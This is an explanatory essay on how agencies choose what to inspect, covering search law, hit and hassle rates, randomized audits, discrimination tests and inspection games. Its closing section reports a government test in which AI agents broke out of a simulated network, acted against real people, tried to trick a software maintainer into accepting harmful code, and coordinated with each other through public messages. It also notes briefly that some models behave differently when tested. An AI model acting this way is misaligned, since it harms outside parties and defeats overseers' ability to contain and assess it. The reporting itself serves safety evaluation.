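In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that OSHA needed a warrant but did not need evidence of a violation at Barlow's. OSHA only had to show that it had chosen the firm under a general plan based on neutral sources. A neutral plan is a rule, fixed in advance, that leaves the inspector no choice about whom to inspect. The Court's example was a plan based on how workers in different industries are spread across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect each part of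 it.

A base rate can be part of such a plan. The government told the Court that it scheduled these inspections based on each industry's accident record and the number of workers exposed. In a later case, according to a Justice Department brief, a federal court in Louisiana upheld a workplace warrant because OSHA had relied on high injury rates for a category of manufacturers.

The agency has to show the judge how the plan led to this firm. In the Barlow's case, OSHA stated in its application only that the inspection was part of a programme. It did not describe the programme or give any facts showing why it covered Barlow's. Without that explanation, a judge cannot tell a firm that the plan selected from one that an inspector dislikes. A neutral plan prevents a fitter from acting on a grudge against one owner, which the cost formulas could not detect.

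Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that OSHA's routine inspections were reasonable but thought they needed no warrant. He pointed out that the Constitution allows warrants only on probable cause, and that a routine inspection, by definition, has no cause to suspect the particular workplace. In his view, the majority had required a warrant but dropped probable cause, the condition that gives a warrant its meaning.

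### Closely regulated industries

Some businesses cannot insist on a warrant. In the Barlow's case, the Court described liquor and firearms as industries with such a long history of government supervision that their owners cannot reasonably expect privacy over their stock. Anyone who enters these trades knowingly accepts this supervision. OSHA wanted the same exception for all businesses in interstate commerce, which would have covered nearly every business, and the Court refused.

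The U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police visited a New York junkyard that dismantled vehicles. They copied down identification numbers and checked them against a police computer. Some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and the owner faced criminal charges. Vehicle dismantling was too new to have a long history of supervision, but the Court treated it as a branch of the older trade in junk and second-hand goods, which New York had regulated for many years. Because the Court chose this broader class, the police did not need a warrant.

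Even in these industries, an inspection without a warrant must meet three conditions, which a federal appeals court summarised in a passage quoted by Alexi. The government must have a substantial interest in the regulation, the inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the scheme must substitute for a warrant by warning owners to expect inspections and limiting the inspectors' discretion. The dissenters in *New York v. Burger* complained that if vehicle dismantling counts as closely regulated, "few businesses will escape such a finding". New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution.

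The dissenters' prediction has not come true so far. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed a city ordinance requiring hotels to show their guest records to police on demand. The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, but the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and vehicle junkyards. That list does not include AI developers. The Court struck down the ordinance because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral party review a demand before they were penalised for refusing it.

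### Demands for documents

An agency can often learn what it needs without entering the premises. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission demanded that salt producers report how they were complying with a court order to stop certain trade practices. The Supreme Court upheld the demand and said that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An agency therefore needs neither individualised suspicion nor a high base rate to make such a demand.

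In *See*, the Supreme Court summarised the rule that an agency's demand for a company's records must be limited in scope, relevant to its purpose and specific enough that complying is not unreasonably burdensome. The company can ask a court to review the demand before facing a penalty. These limits apply to what the agency asks for, so they do little to help a company find out why the agency chose it rather than a competitor.

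An inspector who is already inside cannot use this power to read any files they choose. In the Barlow's case, OSHA claimed that its inspectors needed no warrant to examine any records directly related to an inspection, and the Court rejected the claim.

### Drugs in 60% of the rooms

The rules for criminal searches are stricter and harder to state exactly. In *Hassle*, Bambauer imagines a police officer who asks a judge for warrants to search every student room at Harvard College. The officer's only evidence is a sound study which found that 60% of the rooms contain illegal drugs. Courts refuse to define probable cause as a number, but Bambauer cites a rough estimate of one chance in three. Although 60% is far above that, she thinks any judge would turn the officer down.

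The usual explanation is that the study isn't about any particular room. Bambauer, like Schauer, finds this unsatisfactory because police and judges always rely on generalisations. For example, courts accept an alert from a drug-sniffing dog as grounds for searching a car, although dogs make mistakes and the alert may have nothing to do with the driver's behaviour. They also accept vague observations such as "furtive movements", which she considers less reliable than many statistics and more open to bias.

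Bambauer thinks individualised suspicion has a different benefit, which is to limit how many innocent people the police search. She distinguishes the hit rate, which is the share of searches that find evidence of a crime, from the hassle rate, which is the share of innocent people whom the police search. If the police searched the rooms of all 6,000 students in Harvard's residences, the hit rate would be 60%. But they would also search all of the roughly 2,400 students without drugs, so the hassle rate among students in the residences would be 100%.

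The hassle rate is the false-alarm rate of the method for choosing whom to search. In the boiler example, if inspectors visit 200 houses chosen at random instead of all 1,000, the hassle rate falls from 100% to 20%, while the expected hit rate stays the same.

A high hit rate keeps the hassle rate low only when the crime is rare. Bambauer imagines a Boston police profile that is right one time in three, so police make two fruitless searches for every successful one. Her calculation assumes 403 murders and nearly 90,000 thefts a year in a city of 640,000, which is far more crime than Boston really has. If the profile caught every murderer, police would search 806 innocent people, or 0.13% of the innocent population. If it caught a different thief for each theft, police would make about 180,000 fruitless searches. Bambauer divides that by the whole population to get a hassle rate of 28%, but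 her definition counts only innocent people, which makes the rate about a third.

Her real examples come from New York. In 1997 and 1998, one police unit stopped 45,000 people and arrested 9,500 of them, a hit rate of 21%. The average New Yorker had about a 0.5% chance of a fruitless stop. In 2010 and 2011, the police made nearly 1.3 million stops, about one for every six residents, and only 6% led to an arrest. A federal judge found the later programme unconstitutional, and Bambauer notes that the number of stops was the first fact the judge mentioned.

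The hassle rate also depends on which innocent people are counted. Suppose Harvard stood in a town of 100,000 people where only students had drugs. Searching every student room would give a hassle rate of about 2.5% for the town, but 100% for the students. Police could make almost any programme seem to have a low hassle rate by choosing a large enough population. Bambauer recognises that New York's stops fell unevenly on different neighbourhoods and groups, so a court using her test would need to calculate the rate for each group subject to the searches.

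Another of her examples fits the test less well. In 2011, the court that oversees American foreign-intelligence surveillance learned that the National Security Agency was mistakenly collecting some purely domestic communications. These made up only about 0.2% of a random sample, but the agency collected so many communications that the mistakes came to between 48,000 and 56,000 a year. The court found the practice unconstitutional. Measured against all domestic communications, the hassle rate would be tiny. The ruling suggests that judges care about the total number of intrusions as well as each person's chance of suffering one.

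### Would a lottery make the searches fair?

Police can reduce hassle by making fewer searches. Bambauer would let them use software that detects drug sales on security cameras, provided its alerts are usually right and police respond to only a random selection of them. Police would then be choosing arbitrarily among people who are equally likely to be guilty, but she thinks a lottery is less biased and harder to manipulate than an officer's choice.

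Harcourt and Meares (2011), in *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, would abandon individualised suspicion. They argue that most suspicion is about groups. In *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 case that allowed brief stops on less than probable cause, a detective had watched men pace in front of a shop, look around and confer. He suspected them because he associated such behaviour with crime, and he would have suspected anyone else who behaved the same way. Harcourt and Meares would have courts state how probable a crime must be before police may search, and police would then choose at random among the people who reach that level.

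A lottery at Harvard might select 100 students' rooms to search. If each of the 6,000 students has a separate room, the police would expect to find drugs in 60 of the 100, and the hassle rate would fall from 100% to 1.7%.

Berman (2020) argues in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* that this would still not be enough. In her view, no statistical likelihood, however high, can establish individualised suspicion, because the requirement also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure. Police should be able to explain why they are searching this room rather than another. If smoke and the smell of marijuana come from under a door, they have an explanation, and if they then find no drugs, that needs explaining too. But if they search because of the 60% figure, finding nothing needs no explanation, since four rooms in ten have no drugs. Smith proposed the same test for verdicts,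 which come much later in a case.

Berman also doubts that numerical thresholds would restrain the police. With enough data, the police could find grounds to suspect almost anyone of something, and they would still choose where to look. Courts have not prevented this under the present rules either. She cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's list of traits that courts had accepted as signs of a drug courier, which included being among the first to leave a plane, among the last, and in the middle.

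A lottery answers only part of this objection, because it removes the officer's choice of room but not the choice to look for drugs at Harvard rather than at another college, or for drugs rather than tax fraud. Fixing these choices in advance, for reasons a judge could examine, would come closer to the plan the Court described in the Barlow's case.

Berman limits her argument to arrests, searches and stops that require individualised suspicion, so it does not show that a statistic is an improper reason to inspect a boiler. If her demand for an explanation applied to safety inspections, it would rule out inspections that the Court has accepted since 1967, because a housing inspector often has no reason to enter one flat rather than another of the same age.

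### A truck whose owner had lost his licence

The Supreme Court came close to accepting a statistic in a criminal case in 2020. A sheriff's deputy in Kansas had checked a pickup truck's number plate and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had a revoked driving licence. The deputy saw no traffic offence and didn't try to see who was driving. He assumed, correctly, that it was Glover and stopped the truck.

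In *Kansas v. Glover*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the stop by eight votes to one. A brief traffic stop requires only "reasonable suspicion", a lower standard than probable cause, and a chance well below 51% can be enough. The majority considered it common sense that the owner of a vehicle is often its driver, and cited a report that 75% of drivers with suspended or revoked licences continue to drive. The inference that the owner is driving may fail if the officer has contrary information. For example, an officer who knows that the owner is an elderly man cannot rely on it after seeing a young woman at the wheel. Reichenbach's rule then requires the officer to use the narrower class that this information defines.

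Sotomayor's dissent in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) objected that suspicion should ordinarily rest on something a person did, "not merely the class to which he belongs". She also criticised the statistics. The 75% figure combined suspended and revoked licences, and neither report that the majority cited showed how many Kansas owners with revoked licences kept driving their cars. Even an accurate figure of that kind would not show how likely the owner is to be driving on a given day, because it would count an owner who drives once a month, even if somebody else drives the car on most days.

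The majority said that the stop did rest on individualised suspicion. According to Radford University's *Glover v. Kansas*, Justice Thomas replied that the deputy "did not rely exclusively on probabilities", because he knew that the plate belonged to a matching truck and that its owner had a revoked licence. This doesn't clearly distinguish the case from the Harvard one, where an officer would also combine a fact about each room (that it is at Harvard) with a general fact about such rooms.

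Justice Kagan, in a concurrence that Justice Ginsburg joined, drew a better distinction. Kansas almost never revokes a licence except for serious or repeated driving offences, so the revocation was evidence that Glover himself was willing to break driving laws. Kagan would have seen the case differently if Kansas had suspended his licence for something like unpaid parking tickets or court fees.

Kagan also explained how a driver could use statistics to challenge such a stop. Police often record how many of these stops find an unlicensed driver, and a low enough hit rate could show that the suspicion was unreasonable. In her extreme example, every car has ten drivers and people who lose their licences drive 90% less. If all ten would otherwise drive equally often, an owner who had lost their licence would be driving on only about 1% of trips. But she added that such aggregate statistics cannot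 replace individualised suspicion, so a high hit rate could not justify a stop by itself.

### One firm or a whole sector

European competition law has separate procedures for investigating a single firm and investigating a class of firms. Under Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can inspect a company's premises without warning, but the EU courts require it to have reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement. In *Nexans v Commission* (2012), the Commission had ordered an inspection covering electric cables in general. The EU's General Court found that the Commission had reasonable grounds only for high-voltage underwater and underground cables, and annulled the order for other kinds. The Commission could not extend its suspicion to a wider class of products merely because they were all cables.

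The same regulation lets the Commission open a sector inquiry without suspecting any particular firm, if rigid prices, trends in trade or other circumstances suggest that competition in the sector may not be working. The Commission can then demand information and inspect business premises, but its power to search private homes does not extend to these inquiries.

The Commission used these powers in January 2008, when it opened an inquiry into the pharmaceutical industry. Fewer new medicines were reaching the market, and cheaper generic versions sometimes seemed to arrive late. The inquiry began with unannounced inspections at several drug companies. The Commission said evidence of wrongdoing was not its reason for choosing them. It wanted immediate access to information about patents, lawsuits and settlements because companies could easily withhold or destroy that information. The Commission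 came close to searching firms because of their class, although it still had to choose which ones to visit.

### Purpose, intrusion and the inspector's choice

These rules depend only partly on how much a search intrudes. A roadside stop is usually shorter and less intrusive than a home inspection, yet the deputy needed individualised suspicion for the stop, while a housing inspector can get a warrant because a building is old. The deputy was looking for an offence by a particular person, whereas the inspector wants every building to be safe.

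The two purposes can overlap. Violating a housing code can lead to prosecution, and the inspection in *Burger* led directly to charges over stolen cars. If police could always call a search an inspection, they could avoid the requirement of individualised suspicion. Limiting the inspector's choice makes this harder, because officers cannot easily use a plan fixed in advance to pursue someone they already suspect.

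Suppose a city decides to check all 1,000 boilers of the model with the bad valves, or 200 of them chosen by lot. If a homeowner refuses entry, *Camara* suggests that a judge could issue a warrant based on the type of boiler, even though 98% of the valves are sound. A city fitter who picked the same house without such a plan would have a much weaker case, although the chance of a leak would still be 2%. Police who knew only that 2% of the boilers were stolen could not get a warrant to look for stolen ones.

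The law is less helpful for deciding whether 2% is enough. The American cases require a reasonable programme but leave its design largely to the agency. A plan based on an outdated injury rate can be neutral and still send inspectors to safe factories year after year.

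## How can one tell whether inspections are well aimed?

An agency that suspects it is inspecting the wrong factories will usually check its hit rate, the share of inspections that find the hazard. A high hit rate means inspectors waste few visits, but the rate doesn't count hazards in places they don't visit. If the fitter spends his 200 visits on the March boilers and his detector makes no mistakes, he finds 12 leaks, a hit rate of 6%. His records give no sign of the 8 leaks among the other boilers.

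He could even raise his hit rate by inspecting fewer boilers. If 20 of the March boilers hang in damp cellars and 6 of those leak (these figures are also invented), visiting only those 20 would give him a hit rate of 30%, but he would find half as many leaks as before.

Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an agency learns the truth only about the cases it selects. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform describes how this affects OSHA. When the agency chooses workplaces by injury rate alone, its inspectors visit many firms that comply fully with the rules and miss dangerous firms that misreport their injuries or whose hazards have not yet hurt anyone badly.

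Random inspection avoids the problem because it also picks objects that inspectors would have skipped. The fitter would find fewer leaks among 200 boilers chosen at random than among those from March, but the results would be evidence about the whole class. He could also use them to check whether he was right to concentrate on March.

### Aiming at the wrong hazard

The IRS runs random audits alongside its ordinary ones to measure how accurately people report their taxes. From 2010 to 2014 it examined roughly 13,500 to 15,500 randomly chosen returns a year, almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses 71,878 of these audits to investigate why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others.

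The IRS does not record race, so to measure the gap, the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. These estimates are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that among people given a 30% probability of being Black, about 30% are. The researchers checked this against North Carolina voter records, which include race, and found that the estimates were roughly right.

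They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 30% probability of being Black as three-tenths of a Black taxpayer and seven-tenths of a non-Black one, and compares the two groups' audit rates. The second measures how steeply the audit rate rises with that probability. Judging by the North Carolina records, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two results. For 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

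Among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for working people on low and middle incomes, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. The disparity is therefore not fully explained by the suggestion that Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and that the IRS audits its claimants heavily. Prejudice among auditors is an unlikely cause, since a computer makes most of these selections without information about race. Elzayn and colleagues also divided claimants into ten groups by the amount of unreported tax and estimated a gap in every group, so differences in unreported tax do not fully explain the disparity either.

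Because the IRS had audited the random sample regardless of what the returns showed, the researchers could test other ways of choosing claimants. Choosing them for overclaimed credits, as the main IRS programme for auditing these claimants does, produced a higher audit rate for Black claimants, whereas choosing those with the most unreported tax of any kind produced a lower one. The largest amounts of unreported tax came from people who hid enough business income to qualify for the credit, and most of the worst offenders were not Black. Black claimants seemed more likely to break the rules about which children a taxpayer may claim.

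The share of audits that found overclaimed credits would not have shown that the IRS was missing larger sums of unreported tax. But random audits can't determine which problem the IRS should pursue. About a quarter of EITC payments are improper, which has worried policymakers for years, and the IRS can check a claim about a child cheaply by post. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that targeting total unreported tax would uncover more of it but cost more per audit. They also found that the focus on overclaimed credits didn't explain the whole racial gap in audit rates. The IRS audited Black claimants more heavily than their overclaimed credits alone would imply, perhaps because its data predict some people's errors better than others'.

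### Finding violations or preventing injuries

A hit rate measures how often inspectors find violations, but a safety inspection is supposed to prevent injuries. OSHA tends to inspect dangerous workplaces, so comparing injuries at inspected and uninspected workplaces doesn't show whether inspections prevent injuries. The comparison is fair if a lottery decides which workplaces are inspected.

California's safety agency chose some workplaces to inspect at random. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, with no detectable effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

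A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), used the federal targeting programme described in the first section. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the programme aimed at workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate, and OSHA assigned some of its inspections at random. The study found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. Since that was a 9% reduction, a workplace in the programme would have had about 27 serious injuries in that period without an inspection.

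The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented under other targeting rules. If it had chosen the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many as it did. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, even though some dangerous workplaces may have injuries that an inspector can do little about.

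These estimates are for rules that OSHA did not use, so a trial of the new rules would be stronger evidence. They also concern workplaces that reported many injuries, so they can't show how many injuries an inspector would prevent at a firm that conceals them.

### When a lower hit rate is better

In April 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River without treating it properly against corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. The city had to replace the lead and galvanised-steel service lines that connect homes to the water main, but nobody knew which homes had them. Digging up and replacing a line cost about $5,000, and digging up a safe one wasted about $2,500.

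*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that in one phase of the work in Flint, crews found lead at 165 of the first 171 homes, or 96%. City records had suggested about 40% for the same homes. Officials had picked homes with high lead readings or vulnerable residents, mostly in three neighbourhoods, so the 96% was a misleading guide to the rest of the city. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* puts the share of lead lines in the whole city nearer 40%.

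The researchers, who were advising the city, wanted a cheaper and more representative way to learn about the pipes. They persuaded officials to use a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it up, which can expose a pipe for as little as $250. They chose some of the homes to inspect this way at random and used the results to train a model that estimated the probability of a hazardous line at every address.

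They then compared ways of choosing homes for the $250 check by simulating them on 6,505 homes whose pipes were already known. Always checking the homes most likely to have hazardous pipes gave a hit rate of 91%, and checking at random gave 63%. The method that saved the most money chose homes where the probability of hazardous pipes was near 70%, because checking those was most informative. A very high hit rate is wasteful at the usual costs. If a crew will dig unless a check finds safe pipes, the check saves $2,500 whenever the pipes are safe, so it is worth $250 only if the chance of safe pipes is above 10%. When a hazardous line is more than 90% likely, digging without a check costs less on average.

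A high hit rate does save money on digging. In the replay, the researchers' method raised the rate from Flint's actual 81% to 98% and cut the cost of each replacement by about a tenth. These results may be optimistic, since officials had chosen many of the 6,505 homes because they expected to find lead.

The next inspections look like a natural test of the model. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that in 2017 crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228, about 70%. In 2018 a new contractor, AECOM, set the model aside. By mid-December it had found hazardous pipes at 1,567 of 10,531 homes, or 15%. After the city resumed using the model, the rate returned to 70%, according to the researchers' own account in MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say*.

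The fall from 70% to 15% exaggerates the model's contribution. The mayor had asked for digging in every ward and at every house on selected blocks. There were also fewer bad pipes left to find, because the 2017 crews had worked in the worst areas. Abernethy and colleagues say their model had less influence on which homes the city dug up than on which it checked.

Results from individual wards are better evidence because they come from the same contractor and the same months. From January to August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found it at 156 of them. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46, or 4%. The contractor dug at the most homes in the two wards where the model predicted the least lead.

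The model therefore ranked the wards well, but it may not have been well calibrated. It predicted lead at 80% of homes in the Fifth Ward, and crews found it at 96%, although they may have picked homes that were more likely to have it. The city can use the ranking alone to decide where to dig first, but it needs an accurate probability to decide whether to pay for a $250 check before digging, because the check is worthwhile at 80% and wasteful at 96%.

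Inspections that found no lead also had a benefit that these figures omit. Thousands of households learned that their pipes were copper, and AECOM's project manager told the reporter that residents would not have trusted a computer model on this. But these inspections also meant that other families kept their lead pipes for longer.

### Do equal hit rates show equal treatment?

Hit rates can also help show whether inspectors are harder on one group than another. Comparing how often they inspect each group is not enough, because hazards may be more common in one of them. In 1957 the economist Gary Becker proposed comparing results instead, a method now known as the outcome test. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably demanded more of Black applicants. If police find contraband less often when they search Black drivers than when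 they search white drivers, they are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

It can fail even when inspectors are perfectly fair. Suppose two classes have 100 members each. In both, 90 members have a 1% chance of having the hazard. The other ten have a 60% chance in class A and a 30% chance in class B. Inspectors know these risks and inspect everyone above 20%, whichever class they belong to. Their hit rate is 60% in class A and 30% in class B, so the outcome test suggests a bias against class B that doesn't exist. (These figures, like all those for classes A and B, are invented.)

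Inspectors are biased if their threshold, the lowest risk at which they will act, differs between classes. The hit rate is an average over all members above the threshold, so it depends on how far above it they are. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It can also hide a real bias. Suppose inspectors dislike class A and also visit ten of its members with a 1% risk. They now make 20 inspections in that class and find 6.1 hazards on average, a hit rate of 30.5%. This is almost the same as in class B, so the outcome test does not detect the bias.

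Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to estimate the thresholds directly. They assumed that an officer who stops a car judges how likely the driver is to be carrying contraband, and searches if that probability exceeds a threshold for drivers of that race. For each race in each police department, the data include only a search rate and a hit rate, but there are three unknowns: the drivers' average risk, how widely their risks vary, and the threshold. To make up for this, the researchers assumed that race and department affect drivers' risks separately, and combined the results from many departments.

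They applied this "threshold test" to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina:

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for white and Black drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested a bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested a bias against Black drivers, with an estimated threshold of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers. The researchers think officers could more easily tell which Black drivers had contraband, perhaps because more of it was in plain view.

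Sharad Goel, who helped to devise the threshold test, has since criticised it for depending on the exact form of the model. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) proposes a simpler test, which indicates bias against a group only if police search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. If police use the same threshold for everyone, they should search a group that carries more contraband more often, and those searches should succeed more often. The reverse should hold for a group that carries less. More frequent searches with a lower success rate therefore point to a lower threshold for that group.

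Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated bias against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive at nearly all the others. The test doesn't measure how large a bias is, and an inconclusive result doesn't rule out bias.

The reasoning also requires that one group's share of the people at each risk level either keep rising or keep falling as risk increases. The two invented classes break this condition, since class A makes up half the people at 1% risk, none at 30% and all at 60%. In the original example, inspectors visit 10% of each class, so the new test correctly detects no bias. But if class B had 12 members at 30% instead of 10, fair inspectors would inspect it more often than class A and find less, and the test would wrongly indicate bias.

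Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law-school applicants, bail and police stops, and that small departures from it rarely made the test's result wrong. They accept that the test can fail where risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other. An agency with detailed records on large firms and almost none on small ones should therefore be cautious about using it.

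### Returning to where the last finds were

Agencies use past finds to choose where to inspect next, which can preserve an early mistake. Suppose 2% of boilers leak in each of two districts, and the fitter happens to make 900 visits to the first and 100 to the second. He finds about 18 leaks in the first and 2 in the second. If he divides next year's visits in proportion to these finds, he will again make 90% of them in the first district, although boilers leak at the same rate in both.

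*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that even a small real difference in crime rates can lead police to stop visiting one area altogether. In its model, a single officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of all the crimes recorded so far, and any crime the officer discovers is added to the record. If a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second, because each crime found there makes further visits, and so further finds, more likely.

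They also simulated police patrols using crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. If patrols had been allocated in proportion to drug use, one neighbourhood would have received 57% of them and another 43%, but the model sent all of them to the first. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where police are, reduced the error but did not remove it.

They propose discounting finds from places that police visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. The same correction would reduce both the fitter's 18 leaks in one district and his 2 in the other to 1.8. Dividing finds by visits has the same effect, and the Paris MoU already does this when it rates flags by detentions per inspection.

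Neither correction helps with a place that nobody visits, or when the fitter picks the boilers most likely to be faulty in one district and visits at random in the other. Ensign and colleagues point out that choosing where to go at random would reveal the true rates. An agency can choose just a share of its visits at random and estimate the rates from those visits alone.

The random share reduces the net benefit of the inspections. Suppose the fitter moves 20 of his 200 visits from March boilers to boilers chosen at random from the other 800. At the costs used earlier, a March visit has a net benefit of £939.60 and a visit to one of the others £56.60, so the change costs about £17,700. He has less than a one in five chance of finding even one leak in those 20 visits. With a small random share, it therefore takes several years of results to learn much about a rare hazard. The IRS devotes about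 2% of its audits to its random sample, but it audits so many people that this still produces thousands of cases a year.

### When people respond to inspections

A valve from a bad batch leaks whether or not anyone plans to inspect it, but a landlord deciding whether to pay for a boiler's yearly service may consider the chance of being caught skipping it. Economists study such decisions with a model called the inspection game.

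In the simplest version, a landlord gains g by skipping the service. An inspection costs the inspector C and detects a violation with probability s, the inspection's sensitivity. If it detects one, the landlord pays a penalty F and the inspector gets a benefit B. The model ignores false alarms. If landlords always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, but then landlords would start skipping the service. Behaviour settles only when neither side can do better by changing how often it inspects or skips the service.

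For landlords, this happens when the gain from a violation equals the expected penalty. If q is the probability of an inspection, then g = qsF. For the inspector, the cost of a visit must equal its expected benefit, so if v is the share of landlords who violate the rule, C = vsB. Therefore:

q = g ÷ (sF) and v = C ÷ (sB)

Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping the service saves a landlord £90, the penalty is £1,000, a visit costs £100, a find is worth £2,000 to the inspector, and sensitivity is 90%. The inspector then visits 10% of landlords, and 5.6% of landlords break the rule. The hit rate, which is the violation rate multiplied by the sensitivity, equals C ÷ B (£100 ÷ £2,000), or 5%.

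Doubling the penalty in this model leaves the violation rate unchanged. Landlords are more careful at first, so the inspector finds fewer violations and makes fewer visits, until only 5% of landlords get a visit and violations are as common as before. This result depends on the inspector stopping visits when they aren't worth the cost. If the agency instead commits to visiting 11% of landlords each year, whatever it finds, a violation at the original penalty costs a landlord £99 on average and gains £90, so a landlord who compares the two amounts will comply. The hit rate then falls to zero because the inspections deter violations. If the agency cancelled the visits because they found nothing, landlords would again gain by violating the rules.

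In 2001 the economists Knowles, Persico and Todd used a model of this kind to defend the outcome test. Suppose a second group of landlords gains £180 by skipping the service. The inspector must visit 20% of them to deter them as strongly, but v does not depend on g, so the hit rate is 5% in both groups. Now suppose the inspector dislikes the second group and values a find there at £4,000. The hit rate in that group falls to 2.5%, and the outcome test correctly detects the bias. Infra-marginality disappears because everyone the inspector might visit ends up with the same risk.

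This argument assumes a lot about real people. Simoiu and colleagues note that critics have objected that it requires drivers to know exactly how likely the police are to search them. The evidence on searches also counts against the argument. If everyone worth searching were equally likely to have contraband, searches would succeed equally often whatever prompted them. But Simoiu and colleagues report that searches prompted by the sight of suspected contraband succeeded 52% of the time, far more often than other searches.

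The weaker point about deterrence still holds despite these objections, because people need only a rough idea of the risk to be put off. Justice Kagan suggested that a driver could use a low hit rate to challenge a police stop. A low rate may mean that inspectors are looking in the wrong places, but the hazard may also be rare, or inspections may be deterring people from creating it. Inspectors may also be missing it, perhaps because owners tidy up before a visit or because some AI models behave differently when tested.

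An agency can test these explanations separately. Random inspections show whether hazards are more common in the places it has been skipping. Planting known faults shows how many its inspectors miss. To measure deterrence, it could halve the number of visits in randomly chosen districts and later inspect a random sample in every district. If violations have risen where visits were halved, the earlier inspections were preventing them. The California study of 409 workplaces could not measure this effect because its comparison firms had also been eligible for inspection. The 9% reduction in injuries it found is the effect of receiving a visit, and excludes any reduction that the threat of a visit had already produced in both groups.

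## What hazard rates have been measured across AI systems?

Counting hazards in AI systems requires choosing a unit first, whereas a port counting detained ships already has an obvious one. The smallest unit is the test run, which is one attempt at a task by an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself using software tools). A training run, by contrast, is the process by which a developer makes the model. One model can go through many test runs, and one developer has several models.

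The choice of unit can change the rate a great deal. In a British government test in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in 8% of runs, but two of the seven models (29%) did so at least once. The rate per run helps to predict the next run of the same test, while the rate per model measures how widespread the behaviour is among models.

### Ten test runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated computer network. Seven models made 122 attempts. In ten of them, an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software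 project and trick a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI gives the number of runs for the two models responsible, which are Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Test runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
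| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had run all seven equally often and seen the same rate for each, the overall rate would have been about 3%. The five models with clean records averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 30%.

If the 122 runs were independent, the true rate for this mix of models would probably lie between 4% and 15%. The real uncertainty is wider because one agent's misbehaviour helped others to misbehave. That agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

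The test conditions also made misbehaviour more likely than in normal use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block harmful hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable without going out of bounds. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed some off-limits systems but did not explain what agents were allowed to do on the internet.

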